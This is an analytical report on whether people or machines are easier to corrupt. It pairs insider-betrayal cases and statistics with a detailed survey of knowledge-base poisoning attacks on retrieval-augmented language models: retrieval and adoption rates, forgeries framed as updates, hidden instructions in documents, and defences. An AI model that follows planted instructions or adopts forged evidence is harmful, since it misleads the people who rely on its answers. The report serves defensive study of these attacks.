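# Whether people or machines are easier to corrupt: human and machine reliability as a security question

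## What it means to corrupt a person or a machine

Any organisation that has to give a decision to a person or a machine has a practical reason to ask which is easier to corrupt. A person can take a bribe, give in to a threat or believe a forged letter. Bribes don't work on a machine, but someone can change its conclusions by editing the database it uses, the data it learns from, or the numbers its training produced. Two professions work on the problem, mostly separately. Personnel security deals with employees who might betray their employer, and computer security deals with attacks on machines and data. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, complained that personnel security specialists were mostly not thinking about AI systems that misuse their access, while AI experts were mostly not thinking about insider risk, the security risk that comes from trusting a person or system with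 access.

Suppose an officer in a payments office approves an invoice only if the supplier is listed in a register of approved firms, and a machine in a neighbouring office does the same job with the same register. The owner of a sham company that has never passed any checks could try to get paid in two ways. The owner could change the decider, by bribing or coercing the officer or by altering the machine so that it passes the company's invoices. Or the owner could leave the decider alone and change the evidence, by getting the company's name into the register. An honest officer and an untouched machine would then both follow the rule and approve the payment.

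In this report, to corrupt a decision-maker, human or machine, is to cause it to serve someone else's ends or to reach a conclusion that the true evidence does not support. This is broader than ordinary usage, in which a deceived official is a victim rather than corrupt, but it is close to how computer security uses the word. The Internet Security Glossary, in an extract hosted by the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, defines corruption as an action that harms a system's operation by "adversely modifying system functions or data". Those terms cover both tampering with how the decision-maker works and tampering with the evidence it uses.

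| | Change the decider | Change the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Officer | Bribe, threaten or blackmail the officer | Edit the register, or show the officer a forged approval |
| Machine | Alter the program, the training data or the model itself | Edit the register, or feed the machine a forged document |

A 2018 fraud shows that who or what makes a decision may matter little. Conspirators emailed suppliers of the US Department of Defense links to pages that imitated a government website. Their targets included an employee of a jet-fuel company. They used the log-in details they collected to make changes in government systems, and on 10 October the Department sent $23.5 million owed to the fuel company to the bank account of a used-car dealership in New Jersey. *California Man Found Guilty of Conspiracy to Steal Payments* (Department of Justice, 2022) lists six counts of conviction, none for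 bribery. The group also tried to deceive people with false evidence. When the bank would not release all of the money, a conspirator gave the dealer an altered government contract to show its staff.

The distinction between the decider and the evidence is not always clear. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, observed in *The Age of Integrity*, on his site Schneier on Security, that an AI model cannot distinguish legitimate data from malicious commands. An invoice with a hidden instruction to approve it is therefore evidence that can also corrupt the decider. Something similar happens more slowly with people, as when an officer reads the same false entry every month for five years and comes to accept it as fact. The distinction is still worth keeping because the defences differ. Vetting can reveal debts that make an officer vulnerable to corruption, but protecting the register from false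 entries requires locking it.

### Where a machine's conclusion comes from

Machines reach conclusions in different ways, and a machine's design largely determines how an attacker can corrupt it. The simplest design is a fixed rule written by a programmer, such as "pay if the firm's number is in the register and its status is 'approved'". Anyone who can read the program can see why it paid. The program relies entirely on the register for information about the firm, so an attacker who changes one line there can turn a refusal into a payment every time.

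A trained model has no such instruction. Its developers start from examples, such as a hundred thousand past invoices, each marked to show whether the office was right to pay it. The model consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, whose strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that the training algorithm adjusts these weights when the model makes mistakes, so that its performance improves. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the model's response to a new invoice depends on the weights and the invoice.

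Large general-purpose models are trained in the same way, but on a larger scale. Developers first train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine it for particular uses by training it further on chosen data or by rewarding the outputs they want.

Nobody reading the model's weights would find a line that lists a given firm as approved. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) contrast this with conventional software, in which developers write the instructions that determine behaviour. They argue that security tools can flag a change to written code, whereas harmful examples slipped into the training data become part of the model's learned behaviour and leave no obvious trace. With no register to edit, the owner of the sham company would have to get at the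 training data or the weights, or could simply forge a better invoice. Forgery remains an option because a model that relies on its weights still has to process each case as input. Schneier's example of small stickers on a road sign that fool a self-driving car is also an attack through the input.

A language model, meaning an AI system trained on text that produces text and can also take actions, may combine the two designs. With retrieval, software looks up documents in a database and places them before the model when it answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the arrangement its name. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words and used one model to turn each passage into a list of numbers. A second model did the same for each question. The system then picked the handful of passages whose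 numbers best matched the question's, and a text-generating model received the question together with each passage. In one version of the system, the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is roughly

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

where $z$ runs over the retrieved passages. The term $p(z \mid x)$ measures how well a passage fits the question, and $p(y \mid x, z)$ is the chance that the generator gives that answer after taking in the question and the passage. Weights determine both terms. But $z$ can only be something that is in the database, so whoever edits the database can change the answer without touching a single weight.

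Lewis and colleagues measured how much a system's answers depend on its documents, though for a different purpose. They listed 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each one, first with a 2016 copy of Wikipedia as its database and then with a 2018 copy. With the matching copy, it named 70 per cent of the 2016 leaders and 68 per cent of the 2018 leaders correctly. With the wrong copy, the figures fell to 12 and 4 per cent. The model's weights were the same throughout. The researchers saw this as an advantage because an operator could update the system by replacing its documents. They considered it a key feature that people can write to the system's memory directly, which would also be useful to a forger.

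The experiment is a limited guide to forgery because the researchers swapped an entire encyclopaedia, where a forger might manage one entry, and their generator was tiny by present standards. The documents also do not always determine the answer. On one standard test, the system correctly answered 11.8 per cent of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, presumably using information stored in its weights. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) describes a more direct test of another model, ATLAS, which puts a false answer such as "Milan" into the text to see whether the model repeats it. ATLAS sometimes gave the answer in the text and sometimes the one stored in its weights. An office that uses such a system cannot assume that a true register will always override a corrupted model, or that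 a sound model will detect a false register.

Designers trade speed against ease of revision when they decide where to store a model's knowledge. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) notes that knowledge in the weights is fast to use but hard to revise, because adding or correcting a fact means retraining or rebuilding. Retrieval keeps facts explicit and easy to update. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers commonly connect models to databases of recent facts for that reason. The choice usually depends on cost and how current the facts need to be, but it also determines whether an attacker must target the weights or the database.

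### Integrity and trustworthiness

Security specialists say that data or a system, such as the register, has integrity when nobody has changed it without authority. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists many variants of this definition in its glossary entry *integrity*, most of them about guarding against improper modification or destruction. US law, which NIST also quotes, names integrity as an aim of information security alongside confidentiality and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the data, so a rival cannot read the suppliers' bank details. Availability means that the register is working on the day the invoices fall due.

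Schneier argued at a security conference in March 2026 that integrity has had less attention than confidentiality or availability, as SC Media reported in *RSAC 2026* (2026). Banerjee and Aarne take the same view of AI. They argue that availability gets more attention because an outage immediately costs a company revenue, which gives it a commercial reason to prevent one. For an AI system, they extend integrity to the weights, the training data and the infrastructure that trains and runs the model.

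Schneier distinguishes a narrow sense of integrity, that nobody has tampered with the data, from a broad one, that the data is correct from collection to deletion. Even an honest typing error breaches integrity in the broad sense. The difference matters in the payments office, where a clerk entitled to edit the register could take a bribe to enter the sham company. The change would be technically authorised, but the entry would be false. *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity*, also on Schneier on Security, adds that every transformation of the data should be verifiable. For the register, that would mean recording who made each entry, which would not stop the clerk but would identify them.

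Personnel security starts with whether the decider deserves trust. Martin and Mercer use a widely accepted model with four dimensions. Benign intentions means that the officer wishes the organisation well. Integrity means that the officer meets acceptable ethical standards, including honesty; it does not refer here to unaltered data. Competence is the ability to do the job, and consistency is reliably doing what one has agreed to do.

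Martin and Mercer judge that integrity, competence and consistency carry over to machines reasonably well. Competence and consistency are the easier two, since an office can run a model through thousands of automated tests quickly and without wearing it out. Moral integrity is harder than they allow. A language model can state a falsehood as confidently as a truth, and Martin and Mercer hold that it neither knows nor cares which is which. If that is right, honesty in a machine means only that its output is accurate and free of misleading patterns, which is a narrower standard than honesty in an officer.

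They call the dimension of benign intentions less clear-cut. They suggest treating a system's design and instructions as its intentions, while allowing that deceptive behaviour may also emerge without anyone asking for it. The security question does not require a theory of machine intentions. If someone has planted in a model a disposition to favour the sham company, the office loses its money whether or not "intention" is the right word. The office needs to know whose ends the system's behaviour serves and who was in a position to shape it.

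All four dimensions describe the decider and leave out the information the decider relies on. An officer who scores perfectly on each of them will still pay the sham company if the register lists it, so a judgement of trustworthiness is only as useful as the integrity of that information allows.

### Accident and adversary

Both the officer and the machine make mistakes on their own. Sirindhorn International Institute of Technology's *Threat Consequences* (2013), which sets out the glossary's terms, lists human error as a form of corruption alongside deliberate tampering, and the two may have the same effect on the register. Their causes behave very differently, though. Schneier (2001) explains the difference in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, using a phrase borrowed from Anderson and Roger Needham. A reliable program has to withstand the random faults of what he called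 Murphy's computer, while a secure program has to withstand Satan's computer, where an intelligent opponent repeatedly tries to make it fail in the worst way at the worst time.

Suppose a checking system wrongly passes one unapproved invoice in ten thousand. If the errors are random, the office can estimate its losses and insure against them. But an attacker who discovers which sort of invoice the system wrongly passes will send only that sort, and the error rate will then be close to 100 per cent. Most tests report the average over ordinary cases, which is a poor guide to the worst case an attacker can construct. The same is true of an officer who makes one mistake a year through tiredness but would approve anything if someone threatened their children.

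Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on models into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes the model worse at its job, which ordinary performance tests detect fairly easily. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker's interests, perhaps only when a particular trigger is present, and a subverted model can do well on every routine test. A good record may even help the attacker. Martin and Mercer warn that people over-trust a system that is nearly always right, and so fail to notice one very damaging falsehood. People trust an officer with a spotless twenty-year record in much the same way.

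### Three views of where the weakness lies

Some hold that people are easier to corrupt because an outsider can exploit their needs, fears and loyalties or deceive them with a plausible story. Others hold that machines are easier to alter, because someone who can write to the register, the training data or the weights can change the conclusion without persuading anybody. Still others doubt that the two can be separated, since a corrupted machine can usually be traced to a person who granted the access, accepted the data or failed to check the change.

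## The view that people are the weaker point

Those who see people as the weaker point argue that personal circumstances give outsiders something to offer or to threaten. A payments officer may be behind on a mortgage, resent a missed promotion, or have a brother in a country whose secret police can reach him. A machine has no debts or family to exploit. The Albanian government relied on this reasoning when it named an AI system minister for public procurement in 2025.

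An employer cannot remove pressures such as debt from its staff the way a programmer can remove a flaw from a program. These pressures arise outside work and change from year to year, so a check at hiring finds only the debts a person has at the time. Exploiting them also takes little technical skill. A briber needs money and a way to contact the employee, while someone who wants to alter a model's weights must get into a guarded computer system and know what to change.

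People can also help to hide their own corruption. A bribed officer knows which payments attract a second look and when the auditor is due, and can lie to an investigator. A false entry in a register stays as the forger left it and cannot adapt to avoid detection.

### How a trusted person turns

Intelligence officers often sum up the motives as MICE, for money, ideology, coercion and ego, and many would add grievance. Money works on people who need it and on people who just want more. Someone who turns for ideology comes to believe the other side deserves the secrets or the favour. Coercion may be a threat to harm a relative or to reveal something shameful. A bribe can also lead to coercion, because the briber can threaten to report an officer who has accepted one payment. Ego covers the wish to feel important or cleverer than one's colleagues. A person with a grievance feels the employer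 broke the bargain first, which makes betrayal seem like retaliation.

The UK's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, a government body that advised organisations on security, published a study of more than 120 insider cases in 2013. Money was the main motive in 47 per cent of them and ideology in 20 per cent. Desire for recognition and loyalty to friends, family or country accounted for 14 per cent each, and revenge for 6 per cent. Only 6 per cent of the insiders had taken the job intending to abuse it, while 76 per cent decided for themselves to misuse their access after starting. Outsiders had recruited most of the rest.

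If most insiders turn against their employer only after they join, checks made before hiring cannot detect that intention. This is a serious point in favour of the view that people are the weaker point. The 6 per cent figure may be too low, though, because the study could include only people who had been caught, and foreign intelligence services train the agents they plant to avoid attention.

Ana Montes is an exception in both motive and timing. Cuban intelligence recruited her in 1984, when she was angry about US policy in Central America, and she then took a job at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, where she became a senior analyst on Cuba. She memorised documents at work, typed them up at home, and accepted almost no money beyond her expenses. A colleague reported a vague suspicion of her in 1996, but an interview produced nothing. The report helped only years later, when her agency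 learned that the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent. The FBI arrested her in September 2001, after about 17 years of spying.

### How the cases came to light

Robert Hanssen fits the usual pattern better. He joined the FBI in 1976 and offered secrets to Soviet military intelligence three years later. He kept selling secrets to Moscow, with some long breaks, until his arrest in February 2001, for more than $1.4 million in cash, diamonds and promised bank deposits. He never told his handlers his name. For years the FBI's main suspect was Brian Kelley, an innocent CIA officer. The bureau identified Hanssen only after it paid a former Russian intelligence officer about $7 million for a file that included a recording of Hanssen's voice.

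Criminals can corrupt people without the resources of a state. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed in *Protecting Our Customers* (2025) that criminals had used cash offers to persuade a small group of overseas support agents to copy customer data. Many of the agents worked in Indore, India, for the outsourcing firm TaskUs. Weiss and Roberts reported in *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (2025) that TaskUs paid such workers $500 to $700 a month. Sergio Garcia, an investigator they interviewed, called the agents "the weakest point in the chain" because they had an economic reason to accept bribes.

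*Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) describes a civil complaint alleging that the criminals paid $200 for each photograph of a customer's account, and that one employee sometimes took 200 photographs in a day. At that price, three photographs would have earned an agent about a month's wages. The complaint also alleges that the employee and an accomplice recruited colleagues, and that team leaders joined in. TaskUs rejects the allegations and says it found only two employees who stole data, although it laid off 226 people at the Indore centre in January 2025.

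The breach affected 69,461 people, according to the notice the State of Maine published. Even if the criminals had paid $200 for each of them, the bribes would have come to about $14 million, while Coinbase estimated its own costs at between $180 million and $400 million. The agents could not see passwords or move anyone's money, so the criminals used the stolen details to pose as Coinbase staff and talk customers into sending their funds. They therefore had to corrupt two sets of people, the agents by bribery and the customers by deception.

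Coinbase told customers in its *Notice of Data Breach* that it had discovered the agents through its own monitoring of access to customer records and had fired them before anyone demanded a ransom. How long the thefts had lasted is less clear. The complaint says they began in September 2024, while the Maine notice gives 26 December. The Maine notice also gives 11 May 2025 as the date of discovery, but Weiss and Roberts found a regulatory filing that implied Coinbase knew of the theft by around the turn of the year. Coinbase refused to pay the $20 million ransom and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction. In December 2025 its chief executive announced the arrest of a former support agent in India, as reported in Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

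Low pay made the Coinbase agents cheap to bribe, but Peter Williams was highly paid and still sold his employer's hacking tools. Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a subsidiary of the defence contractor L3Harris that makes such tools for the US government and its allies. He had worked for Australia's signals-intelligence agency, and in 2016 he joined one of the firms that later became Trenchant. According to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, he contacted a Russian broker called Operation Zero in April 2022 and agreed to sell it a first tool for $240,000. By June 2025 he had agreed to sell eight, under contracts worth more than $4 million, and had collected about $1.3 million.

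Williams told the court that he had depression, burnout and money troubles. Prosecutors replied that he had earned more than $2.25 million from his job over the same period, and blamed a growing taste for luxury. Both accounts may be true. Neither side explained why he wrote to the broker when he did, which is discouraging for employers who hope to detect when a loyal manager becomes disloyal.

Trenchant learned from the FBI in October 2024, two and a half years after the first sale, that a foreign broker had some of its code. The company began an inquiry and had Williams oversee it. It then fired one of his subordinates, a developer who denied taking anything, and prosecutors later said Williams had stood by while this man took the blame. In the summer of 2025 Williams sold the eighth tool. Days later he met FBI agents and explained how an insider could have carried the code out of the company's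 isolated network, a method he later admitted using himself.

Agents confronted him that August with his contracts and payment receipts, and he confessed. In his plea agreement, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he admitted to thefts over three years and accepted that they had cost his employer $35 million. A judge sentenced him in February 2026 to 87 months in prison. A program with hidden faults could have leaked the code for just as long, but he also supervised the search for the leak, which a program could not have done.

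Another case from 2026 is still before the courts. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarizes the criminal complaint, which alleges that OpenAI staff found an encrypted recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a port behind a television in an executive conference room. The complaint also alleges that the company concluded someone had put it there about two days earlier, and that camera footage showed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that a team found the device during a sweep for surveillance equipment.

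Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to a single charge of intercepting oral communications. His motive, if the allegation is true, is unknown. In October prosecutors suggested that he might have wanted to improve his business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. By late November they had told the court they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign state. But a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI, and trade-secret material on his computer. The judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story" before the court, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. His trial is due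 to begin in January 2027.

The case therefore cannot yet count as an example of a corrupted insider. Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, is a firmer example from the same industry. In 2022, a US court found him guilty of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to identify critics on the platform.

### How often people turn

Cases of this kind are memorable partly because they are unusual, and a handful of them cannot show how likely a given officer is to turn. For that, people usually cite surveys. The best known is the annual analysis of data breaches by Verizon, the US telecommunications company. Decarne's *Insider Risk Management & Data Protection* cites the 2026 edition's finding that human-driven weaknesses played a part in 62 per cent of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches.

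Very little of that 62 per cent has to involve betrayal. A chart from the 2025 edition, which DomainTools reproduces, divides the human element into overlapping categories: abuse of log-in details (32 per cent), "social actions" such as deceiving staff (23 per cent), errors (14 per cent) and interaction with malicious software (7 per cent). An employee whose password a criminal has stolen may have done nothing wrong. Since the 2024 edition, Verizon has also excluded insiders' deliberate misuse of access, such as a clerk copying customer files for personal profit, because it wanted to measure what staff training could improve.

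Software flaws are also a candidate for the weakest point. Verizon (2026) found that 31 per cent of breaches began with an attacker exploiting a software flaw, which put flaws ahead of stolen credentials as the most common way in for the first time in 19 years. This does not contradict the 62 per cent figure, because a breach that begins with a software flaw can still involve a person later. But anyone who cites Verizon to show that people are the main way in is using an out-of-date ranking.

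The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, focuses on insiders and what they cost in a study sponsored by DTEX, which sells software for managing insider risk. According to the trade press, the latest edition attributes 53 per cent of incidents to negligence, 27 per cent to malice and 20 per cent to employees whom an outsider had manipulated. Negligence is not corruption in the sense used here, since a careless employee is not serving anyone else's ends. The other 47 per cent might qualify, though some of the malicious insiders will have acted purely for themselves. Ponemon draws its figures from organisations that have already had insider incidents, so the figures do not show how likely an office that has never had one is to have one next year.

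Calculating a true rate requires a count of everyone who was trusted, including those who did nothing wrong. The US military's Personnel Reliability Program comes closer to providing one. Its supervisors and medical staff keep monitoring people who work with nuclear weapons after they pass the initial screening. Pentagon figures that the physician Herbert Abrams compiled in 1991 show roughly 5,000 removals a year in the mid-1970s among just under 120,000 people, or about 4 per cent a year.

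The figure supports the claim that people change after an employer has decided to trust them. It is much weaker evidence of betrayal, because the usual grounds for removal included drug and alcohol abuse, negligence and poor mental health. The rate also depends on how strict the supervisors are. A commander who removes people at the first sign of trouble will have a higher rate than one who ignores it, and probably a more reliable unit.

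Hidden cases distort all of these numbers. Verizon can analyse only breaches that somebody noticed, and companies can report to Ponemon only incidents they have recognised. The true number of corrupt insiders is twice the known number if investigators catch half of them, and ten times the known number if they catch a tenth. Nobody knows which is closer. The Hanssen and Montes cases show that a spy can work inside a security agency for well over a decade, and in any year before 2001 both would have been counted as loyal employees.

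The gap may also distort what researchers believe about motives. Williams put $300,000 towards a house in Washington while the FBI was investigating the thefts, and his payments left receipts for agents to find. Montes took almost nothing, so she left no such trail. If insiders who act for money are easier to catch, money will look like a more common motive than it is.

### Why most people do not turn

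Most people in positions of trust never betray it, which is the main objection to this view. Nearly everyone has debts, relatives or grievances, so if these were enough to turn people, corruption would be far more common. Even in the nuclear programme, where supervisors were looking for reasons to remove people, about 96 per cent kept their certification in a typical year. Some of those who stay honest are afraid of prison, but many have a sense of duty or would be ashamed to take the money. A machine has no personal ties for a blackmailer to use, but it also lacks the reasons to behave well that such ties give people.

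People also sometimes refuse improper orders from those with power over them. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate affair. Richardson resigned instead, and so did his deputy, William Ruckelshaus. The next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. Nixon needed only one of the three to agree, but the refusals still mattered because they showed the public that something was wrong. In experiments, too, people have refused dishonest instructions more often than language models have.

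Corrupting a person also exposes the briber. An offer reveals the plan to someone who may report it, and anyone who accepts can later testify. Coinbase tried to exploit this with its reward, which gave everyone who knew the criminals a reason to turn them in. Dealing with Williams also had consequences for Operation Zero. The US Treasury announced sanctions against the firm and its owner on the day Williams was sentenced, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer*.

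How much protection this gives depends on whom the briber needs. Suppose a briber approaches the staff of a large office one at a time. Each person accepts with probability $p$, reports the offer with probability $r$, and otherwise ignores it. The briber continues until someone accepts or someone reports. The chance that an acceptance comes first is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (1-p-r)^k\,p = \frac{p}{p+r}$$

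where $k$ is the number of people who ignore the offer before anyone responds. If one person in a hundred would accept and ten in a hundred would report, the briber succeeds about 9 per cent of the time. If only one in a hundred would report, the chance rises to 50 per cent, although 99 per cent of the staff are still unwilling to take the bribe. These numbers are invented, but they show why an honest majority is not enough if it keeps quiet. The criminals who targeted Coinbase could use almost any support agent who had access to the records. Someone who needs one particular officer to approve one particular invoice gets a single attempt, and at these odds it fails 99 times in a hundred.

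The calculation assumes that the briber approaches the employee first. Hanssen and Williams both approached their buyers and concealed their names, so neither buyer had to risk making an offer to an honest employee. The British study suggests that this is a large gap in the defence, since about three-quarters of its insiders had acted on their own initiative. Some of them had no outside buyer, so honest colleagues had no briber to report.

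## The view that machines are easier to alter: changing the database

The view that machines are easier to corrupt is appealing mainly because someone can edit a database without having to persuade anybody, whereas a person who is offered a bribe can refuse or report it.

The fixed rule in the payments office is the clearest case. If someone changes the sham company's status in the register from "refused" to "approved", the program pays every invoice from then on. The attacker can be certain of this beforehand, because the same record always produces the same result. An officer, by contrast, might remember turning the company down last month.

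A language model that uses retrieval is less predictable. An altered document must pass through two more stages before it changes an answer, and experiments often measure only one of them.

### How a planted document reaches an answer

Suppose the office replaces its program with a language model that looks up documents about suppliers, and an officer asks it whether the sham company is approved. Software scores each passage in the database by how well it matches the question, as in the system Lewis and colleagues built. It then gives the model the highest-scoring passages, often the top five in experiments, and the model writes its answer.

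The score measures whether a passage is about the same thing as the question, not whether it is true. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated team of drones and ground robots that guards several gates under written rules. They planted a rule that sent every machine to the north gate. For the command "Secure all the gates", the planted rule scored 0.844, while the highest-scoring genuine rule, which required at least one machine at each gate, scored 0.832. The planted rule therefore ranked first, although following it would have left the other gates unguarded.

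Researchers call this knowledge-base poisoning, which means adding or altering documents so that a model gives an answer the attacker has chosen. As Lu, Li and colleagues point out in *ToxicRAG* (2026), a planted document must meet two conditions. The system has to retrieve it, and the model has to adopt its claim. If $R$ stands for retrieval and $A$ for adoption, the attack success rate, or the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the chosen answer, is

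$$P(\text{success}) = P(R)\, P(A \mid R)$$

where $P(A \mid R)$ is the chance of adoption once the system has retrieved the document. Suppose the system retrieves a forged approval for 80 of 100 questions about the sham company, and the model accepts it in half of those cases. The forgery then succeeds 40 times in 100. If the forger rewrites it so that the model accepts it 80 per cent of the time, but the new wording matches the questions less well and retrieval falls to 50 per cent, the success rate is still 40 per cent.

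### Whether the system retrieves it

Many early demonstrations skipped retrieval by giving the malicious text directly to the model. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a system would retrieve such text itself, using 11 standard document collections on subjects such as news, finance and science. The system never retrieved ordinary malicious text in response to natural questions. When they tailored the text to a particular question, the system retrieved it almost every time, at a cost as low as $0.21 per question.

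The planted text could carry any instruction, even a command to copy out secret keys, so it might have had nothing to do with the user's request. A forger in the payments office may not have to tailor a false entry as much as these results suggest, because an entry about a supplier is already relevant to a request about that supplier.

Solanki and colleagues started with 60 genuine rules and a system that retrieved three for each command. After they added one planted rule, the system retrieved it for 17 of 20 commands. They wrote the rule without knowing the exact commands, but they knew which software did the matching and which words the operators tended to use. When they planted five rules, these took up an average of 2.65 of the three places, which left the model with almost no genuine rules to read.

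The 85 per cent is a retrieval rate, although the paper describes this as corrupting mission decisions. Solanki and colleagues counted a mission as a failure whenever a planted rule reached the model, whatever the model then decided, so their results don't show how often the robots would have abandoned a gate.

In a larger database, a planted document competes with more documents, but size alone is weak protection against text written for a known question. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted passages in a collection of 5.2 million and tested 100 questions. With one planted passage per question, the attacker's chosen text appeared in 60 answers. It had appeared in 17 before anything was planted, so the attack can't be credited with all 60.

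### Whether the model adopts it

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) separates retrieval from adoption more clearly. The study loaded official UK guidance on building requirements, such as the minimum width of an escape stair, into a retrieval system that used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a recent model. It used 150 questions written for the test, with known answers, in two groups of 75, and planted passages that gave wrong answers, mostly false figures. The system answered each question three times, giving 225 answers per group.

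With one planted passage per question, the system cited that passage in all 225 answers in both groups. But the attacker's answer replaced the true one in only 16 per cent of answers in one group and 10.7 per cent in the other.

The genuine evidence explains much of the gap. Planting a false passage left the correct ones in place, and a typical answer cited about three and a half genuine passages alongside the false one. Still, the true answer was missing from 40 per cent of answers in one group and 34 per cent in the other, and often the attacker's version was missing too. With an untouched database, only 6 of 444 answers were entirely wrong. An attacker would therefore usually have failed to get a particular stair width into the answer, but at least a third of the time the architect would not have been given the correct width.

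When He planted five passages per question, the attacker's answer replaced the true one 22 and 27 per cent of the time. The system had already been retrieving the planted text every time, so retrieval cannot explain the increase. But planted passages rose from about 22 to 42 per cent of everything the answers cited. Overall, the attack succeeded 18 per cent of the time whether the false figure relaxed a safety requirement or tightened it.

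These rates probably understate the danger, because He counted an attack as successful only if the true answer had disappeared. In three further cases, He planted a fake notice of a 2026 amendment. All 18 answers repeated the false figure and said the amendment had replaced the original rule. One typical answer gave 800 mm as the width of an escape stair in the 2019 text, then added that a 2026 booklet had changed it to 900 mm. The scoring marked many of these answers as correct because they still included the true figure, although a builder would have followed the false one. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a test can count an attack as failed even when it would have misled a reader.

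How the forger writes the document also affects how often the system's answers change. Lu and colleagues compared simple planted documents with more elaborate ones that presented the false answer as a new discovery. On one set of 100 questions, the system retrieved planted text every time with both kinds. The simple documents changed 30 to 46 per cent of answers, depending on the model, and the elaborate ones 86 to 91 per cent.

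On another set, the system retrieved planted text for 88 per cent of questions with the simple documents and 66 per cent with the elaborate ones. Yet with one model, Llama-3-8B, the simple documents succeeded 37 per cent of the time and the elaborate ones 62 per cent. Dividing success by retrieval gives adoption rates of about 42 per cent for the simple documents and 94 per cent for the elaborate ones. These rates are rough because Lu and colleagues counted the retrieval of any planted document, including one written for a different question. Their first set was also an unusually easy target, since it had at most 127 genuine passages beside 100 planted ones, and few real databases contain such a high share of forgeries.

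### What removing the planted text restores

If a false document changed an answer, removing the document should reverse the change. Dahal and Xiong tested this with Llama-3-8B and 100 general-knowledge questions. They planted five passages for each question, and the attacker's chosen text appeared in 90 answers that had not contained it before. They then withheld the planted passages from the model and asked the questions again, without letting the system fetch replacements. The text disappeared from 87 of the 90 answers.

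A program counted these answers by searching each one for the attacker's text, so an answer that mentioned the false claim in order to reject it also counted. The results therefore don't show that 90 correct answers became wrong and 87 became correct again. When Dahal and Xiong had another AI model judge the same 100 answers, it classified 59 as endorsing the false claim and gave no definite verdict on another 25.

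An answer without the attacker's text isn't necessarily correct, either. The system retrieved only five passages, so five planted ones could fill every place, and removing them could leave the model with nothing to read. An answer of "I don't know" would then have counted among the 87. The experiment shows that the planted passages caused nearly all of the new answers, but not how many correct answers returned after the passages were removed.

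Two other studies did measure correct answers, and both found a large recovery. *TRIS* (2026) reports that a filter for planted documents raised the share of correct answers from 13–33 per cent under attack to 58–76 per cent. In a variant of He's attack, the system answered 42 per cent of the targeted questions correctly. Blocking every document not on an official list raised this to 86 per cent, close to the unfiltered system's 90 per cent on questions that were not targeted. Both results depend on identifying the right documents to exclude, which is a separate problem.

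He also found that a false claim can keep affecting answers after the system loses access to the document it came from. The system had read all the documents in advance and built a map of how the things they mentioned were related, with a short description of each. Some of the planted claims had ended up in those descriptions. After He blocked the planted passages, the system still gave the attacker's answer instead of the true one 5 times out of 216. In two such cases from a repeat of the test, He traced the false claim to the descriptions. An office that deletes a forged approval therefore also needs to rebuild any summary or index that drew on it.

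### Stronger models and competing evidence

Many of these experiments used small open models, which anyone can download and run but which are far behind the best systems. The results may therefore overstate how well forged passages work against better models. Dahal and Xiong found that the attack worked almost as well when they moved from Llama-3-8B to a version of Llama with nearly nine times as many weights. The number of answers out of 100 that contained the attacker's text fell from 60 to 57 with one planted passage per question, and from 96 to 95 with five.

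In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) compared eight models, including several more capable ones. They used three sets of 100 questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack, and planted one document per question. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the three sets for three kinds of document and four of the models.

| Model | Plain false statement | Text styled as an instruction | False answer presented as an update |
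|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (small, open) | 61–73% | 41–57% | 70–85% |
| GPT-4o | 25–44% | 36–59% | 36–57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40–66% | 91–99% | 80–91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30–46% | 53–57% | 69–91% |

GPT-5.5 resisted plain false statements much better than Mistral-7B did, but the two were about equally vulnerable to false updates. GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-4o on all three kinds of document. Newer models are therefore not always harder to mislead, and how a model handles one kind of forgery does not reliably predict how it will handle another.

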